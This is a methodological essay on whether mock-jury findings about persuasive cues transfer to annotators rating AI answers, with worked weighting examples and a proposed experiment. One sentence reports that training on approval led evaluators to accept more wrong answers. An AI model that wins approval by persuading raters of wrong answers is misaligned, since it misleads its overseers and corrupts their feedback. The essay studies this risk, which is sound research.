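The formula can't estimate the effect of a cue in a condition that nobody studied. Suppose 60% of a project's annotators work against a strict timer, the other 40% are high-effort readers, and the experiment had no time limit. The effect on high-effort readers is 5 points, so they contribute 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, to the overall effect. The timed readers' contribution is unknown. If half of them would accept the answer without the cue, the cue could change their acceptance rate by anything from −50 to 50 points, so the overall effect could be anything from −28 to 32 points.

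Assumptions can narrow this range if someone is willing to defend them. If hurried readers respond at least as strongly as low-effort ones, and no cue of this kind adds more than 40 points, the overall effect lies between 14 and 26 points. The added precision comes from these assumptions, and a larger mock jury experiment without a timer would not provide it.

Adjusting for a stand-in can also give the wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers measured people's language skills instead of their age. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may be of very different ages, and the response depends on age. Education could mislead a developer in the same way. Among graduates who read a mock trial at leisure, only 20% might make little effort, giving an effect of 8 points. If 80% of graduates paid by the piece make little effort, the effect among them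 is 17 points. A developer who matched the two groups on education would predict 8 points, less than half the actual effect.

A third difficulty arises when the cue itself changes how hard people work. A row of citations might persuade some readers that they needn't check the answer. Suppose that in the invented example, 20% of annotators make little effort without the cue but 60% do once they see it. If those who stop making an effort accept answers at the same rate as other low-effort annotators, acceptance with the cue is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 55%, or 64%. The effect is then 14 points, but the formula gives only 8 because it keeps the low-effort share at 20%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the correct weights in such a case are the shares of each group after people have received the treatment. The developer would therefore need data on how annotators' effort responds to the cue.

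Besides differing in who they are and the conditions they work in, mock jurors and annotators see different things and answer different questions. A juror may see a witness's doctorate and give a verdict, while an annotator sees a citation and chooses between two answers. Reweighting the readers can't correct for these differences. In such cases a researcher may be able to predict only the direction of an effect, which requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, study agreement in sign within a formal framework for accumulating evidence across studies.

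### Combining courtroom and annotator evidence

Once a developer has some evidence from annotators, it can be combined with the courtroom evidence. The usual method gives each estimate a weight of one divided by its variance, which is its standard error squared, so more precise estimates count for more. To allow for doubt about whether the mock jury result applies to annotators, the developer adds a second variance to it before calculating the weight:

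weight of the mock jury estimate = 1 / (standard error² + transfer standard deviation²)

The transfer standard deviation measures how far the true effect on annotators typically is from the true effect on mock jurors. It is zero if the two effects are always identical.

In another invented example, a mock jury experiment estimates that a cue adds 12 points, with a standard error of 3. A smaller experiment on annotators estimates 20 points, with a standard error of 5. The table compares the results under two assumptions, one that the cue has the same effect on jurors and annotators, and the other that the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 10 points.

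| | No doubt about transfer | Transfer standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the mock jury estimate | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/(9 + 100) = 0.009 |
| Weight of the annotator estimate | 1/25 = 0.040 | 1/25 = 0.040 |
| Mock jury share of the total weight | 74% | 19% |
| Combined estimate | 14.1 points | 18.5 points |
| Standard error of the combined estimate | 2.6 points | 4.5 points |

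The mock jury experiment is more precise than the annotator experiment, so it would get most of the weight if we were certain that its result transferred to annotators. With a transfer standard deviation of 10, it adds about as much information as 23% more people in the annotator experiment would. That makes an existing courtroom study worth using, but it doesn't justify running a new one for this purpose. Even a mock jury experiment with millions of participants would get at most 20% of the weight, because a larger sample doesn't make mock jurors more like annotators.

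With no annotator evidence, the calculation gives an estimate of 12 points, with a 95% range from about −8 to 32. This implies about an 87% chance that the cue raises acceptance among annotators. The developer can reasonably expect an increase but knows very little about its size.

Adding variance alone is appropriate if the mock jury result is as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer has a specific reason to expect an error in one direction, they should shift the estimate as well as widen its range. For example, a cue might have a stronger effect when annotators compare explanations side by side than it did in a mock jury study that tested one explanation at a time.

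### Choosing a value for the doubt

Nobody has measured a transfer standard deviation for mock jurors and annotators, so the figure of 10 points is only an illustration. Several kinds of evidence could support an estimate.

One estimate comes from Mitchell's comparisons of laboratory and field results, which differed with a standard deviation of 0.18 on a correlation scale. For a yes-or-no judgment that divides people about evenly, this is roughly 18 percentage points, which would reduce the mock jury share to 7%. That share may be too low, because mock jurors and annotators both read text online, or too high, because the result comes from a single experiment.

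Another source of uncertainty is the variation between experiments on the same effect. In the meta-analysis of irrelevant neuroscience, the predicted range for a new experiment implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.23, or roughly 9 percentage points on an evenly divided judgment. Without eight outlying results, it would be about 4 points. If the courtroom evidence is one experiment instead of an average, its own true effect may also be unusual, which multiplies the uncertainty by the square root of two, to about 13 points with the outliers and 6 without. Moving from mock jurors to annotators is very unlikely to reduce this variation.

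The best evidence would come from measuring the same effects in both groups and seeing how far they differ. One pair of results is almost useless for this. In the invented example, the estimates of 12 and 20 differ by 8 points, which chance alone could easily produce. Even with ten pairs measured without error, if the true standard deviation of the differences were 10 points, its 95% interval would run from about 7 to 18.

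Given this evidence, transfer standard deviations from about 5 to 20 points all seem defensible. A smaller value suits a crowd worker who reads and rates one technical explanation, and a larger one suits a specialist who compares code. Over that range, the mock jury share of the weight falls from 42% to 6%, but the combined estimate rises only from 16.6 to 19.5 points. People who disagree about transfer may therefore still agree about what to do. For example, a developer might decide to remove a cue from the answers that annotators see if it adds more than 15 points. The combined estimate falls below 15 only if the transfer standard deviation is less than about 2.4 points, and that much confidence in transfer would be hard to justify.

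Annotator evidence can also need extra variance to allow for doubt. An experiment that uses answers from a two-year-old model measures reactions to that model. If its results typically differ from current ones by 5 points, the variance of the annotator estimate doubles from 25 to 50, and the weight given to the mock jury evidence rises from 19% to 31%. Munger's argument about decay therefore weakens old evidence from both sources, and it does not always weaken courtroom evidence more.

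### Four findings

None of the four findings below has the measurements the formulas require, so the judgments in the table are informal. "Direction" means that, before testing, a developer could reasonably expect the effect to have the same sign among annotators.

| Courtroom or laboratory finding | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials persuade more when testimony is complex | Tentatively | No |
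| People favour the side whose explanation satisfies them | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant technical detail makes an explanation more satisfying | Yes, for non-specialists | Only as a rough starting estimate |
| Deliberation helps people recognize the better expert | No | No |

Cooper and colleagues' finding about credentials and complexity has a two-route explanation that doesn't depend on the courtroom, and the contrasting reactions of researchers and the public to citations are consistent with that explanation. This gives developers some reason to check for signs of authority first on the items that annotators find hardest.

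The estimate of the effect's size comes from one small experiment, and the later test with a DNA expert found no comparable interaction. To adjust for the mix of items, the developer would need to know how often annotators cannot follow an answer. The developer could measure this by, for instance, asking annotators to explain the answer in their own words. But multiplying even a carefully measured share by the effect size from the PCB trial would produce a number that looked far more reliable than it was.

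Satisfaction is different because, for annotators, it is close to the outcome itself. A developer who asks which answer is better should expect people to choose the one whose explanation satisfies them more. They may do so even when that answer is wrong. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people's sense of understanding is often unrelated to whether an explanation is accurate. People prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. The experiment in which training on approval led evaluators to accept more wrong answers directly supports the direction of this effect.

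The courtroom figures for satisfaction are correlations, so they cannot give the size of an effect on annotators, however well the two groups match. The transport formula starts with the result of setting x, and reweighting a correlation for a new population only gives another correlation. The general direction of the findings also does not guarantee the effect of any one feature. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying, but length had no significant effect on the researchers who compared scientific answers.

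The finding that irrelevant technical detail makes explanations more persuasive has the strongest case for applying to annotators. It rests on dozens of experiments, many of which asked people to read a short explanation and rate it, much as an annotator does. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. If half of a project's annotators were specialists unaffected by the detail, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations among the others would average 0.14 overall.

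That is a reasonable starting estimate for ratings of satisfaction, though its margin of error is wide. The estimate should be much lower for judgments of whether a claim is true, since the effect on agreement was only about a third as large. Statistics or legal citations may also impress people less than neuroscience, which most of the experiments used.

The reader's prior beliefs also seem to matter. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants found the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with what they already believed, and rated the same study poorly when it did not. Many annotators judge answers on subjects they have no strong opinion about, so they may show neither reaction. For answers about politics or crime, a developer would have to know what the annotators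 believed to predict even whether neuroscience would raise or lower their ratings.

Findings about deliberation should get the least weight, since most annotators don't discuss their ratings. For projects that do let them confer, the courtroom evidence is mixed. *Science in the Jury Box* reports that jurors understood DNA evidence better after deliberating, but Salerno and colleagues concluded that the benefit of discussion depended on the cross-examination. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that juries that made more comments were less likely to agree on the verdict supported by the better science. Divided juries may have needed to talk for longer, but the result gives developers no reason to expect that more discussion will produce better ratings.

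### An experiment on both groups

One experiment could settle much of this by giving the same materials to mock jurors and working annotators. Each item would contain two short written opinions on a technical question with a known answer, such as whether a chemical could have caused an illness. Half of each group would read them as testimony from opposing experts in a civil case and decide which side should win. The other half would read them as two AI answers and choose the better one. A civil case is better than a criminal one here because jurors need only decide which side is more likely to be right, which is closer to comparing two answers.

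Giving both tasks to both annotators and mock jurors would show whether differences in their responses come from the people or the task. If the two groups respond alike on each task, but both respond differently when the text is called testimony, recruiting more representative mock jurors would not make courtroom results more useful to developers. If the groups respond differently but the task makes no difference, reweighting the results for effort or expertise may be enough to make them useful.

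The researchers would randomly add a cue, either a credential or an irrelevant technical passage, to one of the two opinions. They would also vary how difficult the material was and whether the opinion with the cue was correct. Participants would say which opinion was right and how satisfying they found each one. This would show whether the cue made people accept false claims or only made the writing more satisfying.

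Half of the participants would receive a flat payment and half a bonus for correct answers. According to the two-route theory, the bonus should reduce the influence of the cues on easy items, but much less on items that people cannot follow. The researchers could roughly measure effort by recording the time spent on each item and asking short questions about its content. They could then test whether reweighting mock jurors by effort predicts the results for annotators. They should also check whether the cues themselves reduce effort.

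If each person judged ten items, and susceptibility to a cue varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 340 annotators and 340 mock jurors would be enough to estimate the difference in a cue's effect between the two groups to within 5 points either way. The same 680 people would give equally precise comparisons between the two tasks and between the two kinds of payment. The estimate of how differently the bonus affects annotators and mock jurors would be precise only to within 10 points. Since real jurors decide one case, the researchers should also report results for the first item separately, to see whether responses change with practice.

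Testing the effect of discussion would require more people. Some participants would discuss the question in groups of three and agree on an answer. Others would spend the same time reconsidering alone, and the researchers would then group them in threes and take each group's majority view. Comparing a cue's effect on the two kinds of group to within 5 points would take about 680 groups, or just over 2,000 people.

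The annotators should work in their usual software, at their usual pace and under their usual quality checks, so a developer or its contractor would have to cooperate. Each cue would then provide a matched pair of effects for estimating the transfer standard deviation. Two cues would be too few for a good estimate, so later rounds should add others, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. An experiment lasting a few hours would still not show what happens to annotators who rate answers for months while developers train the model on their choices.
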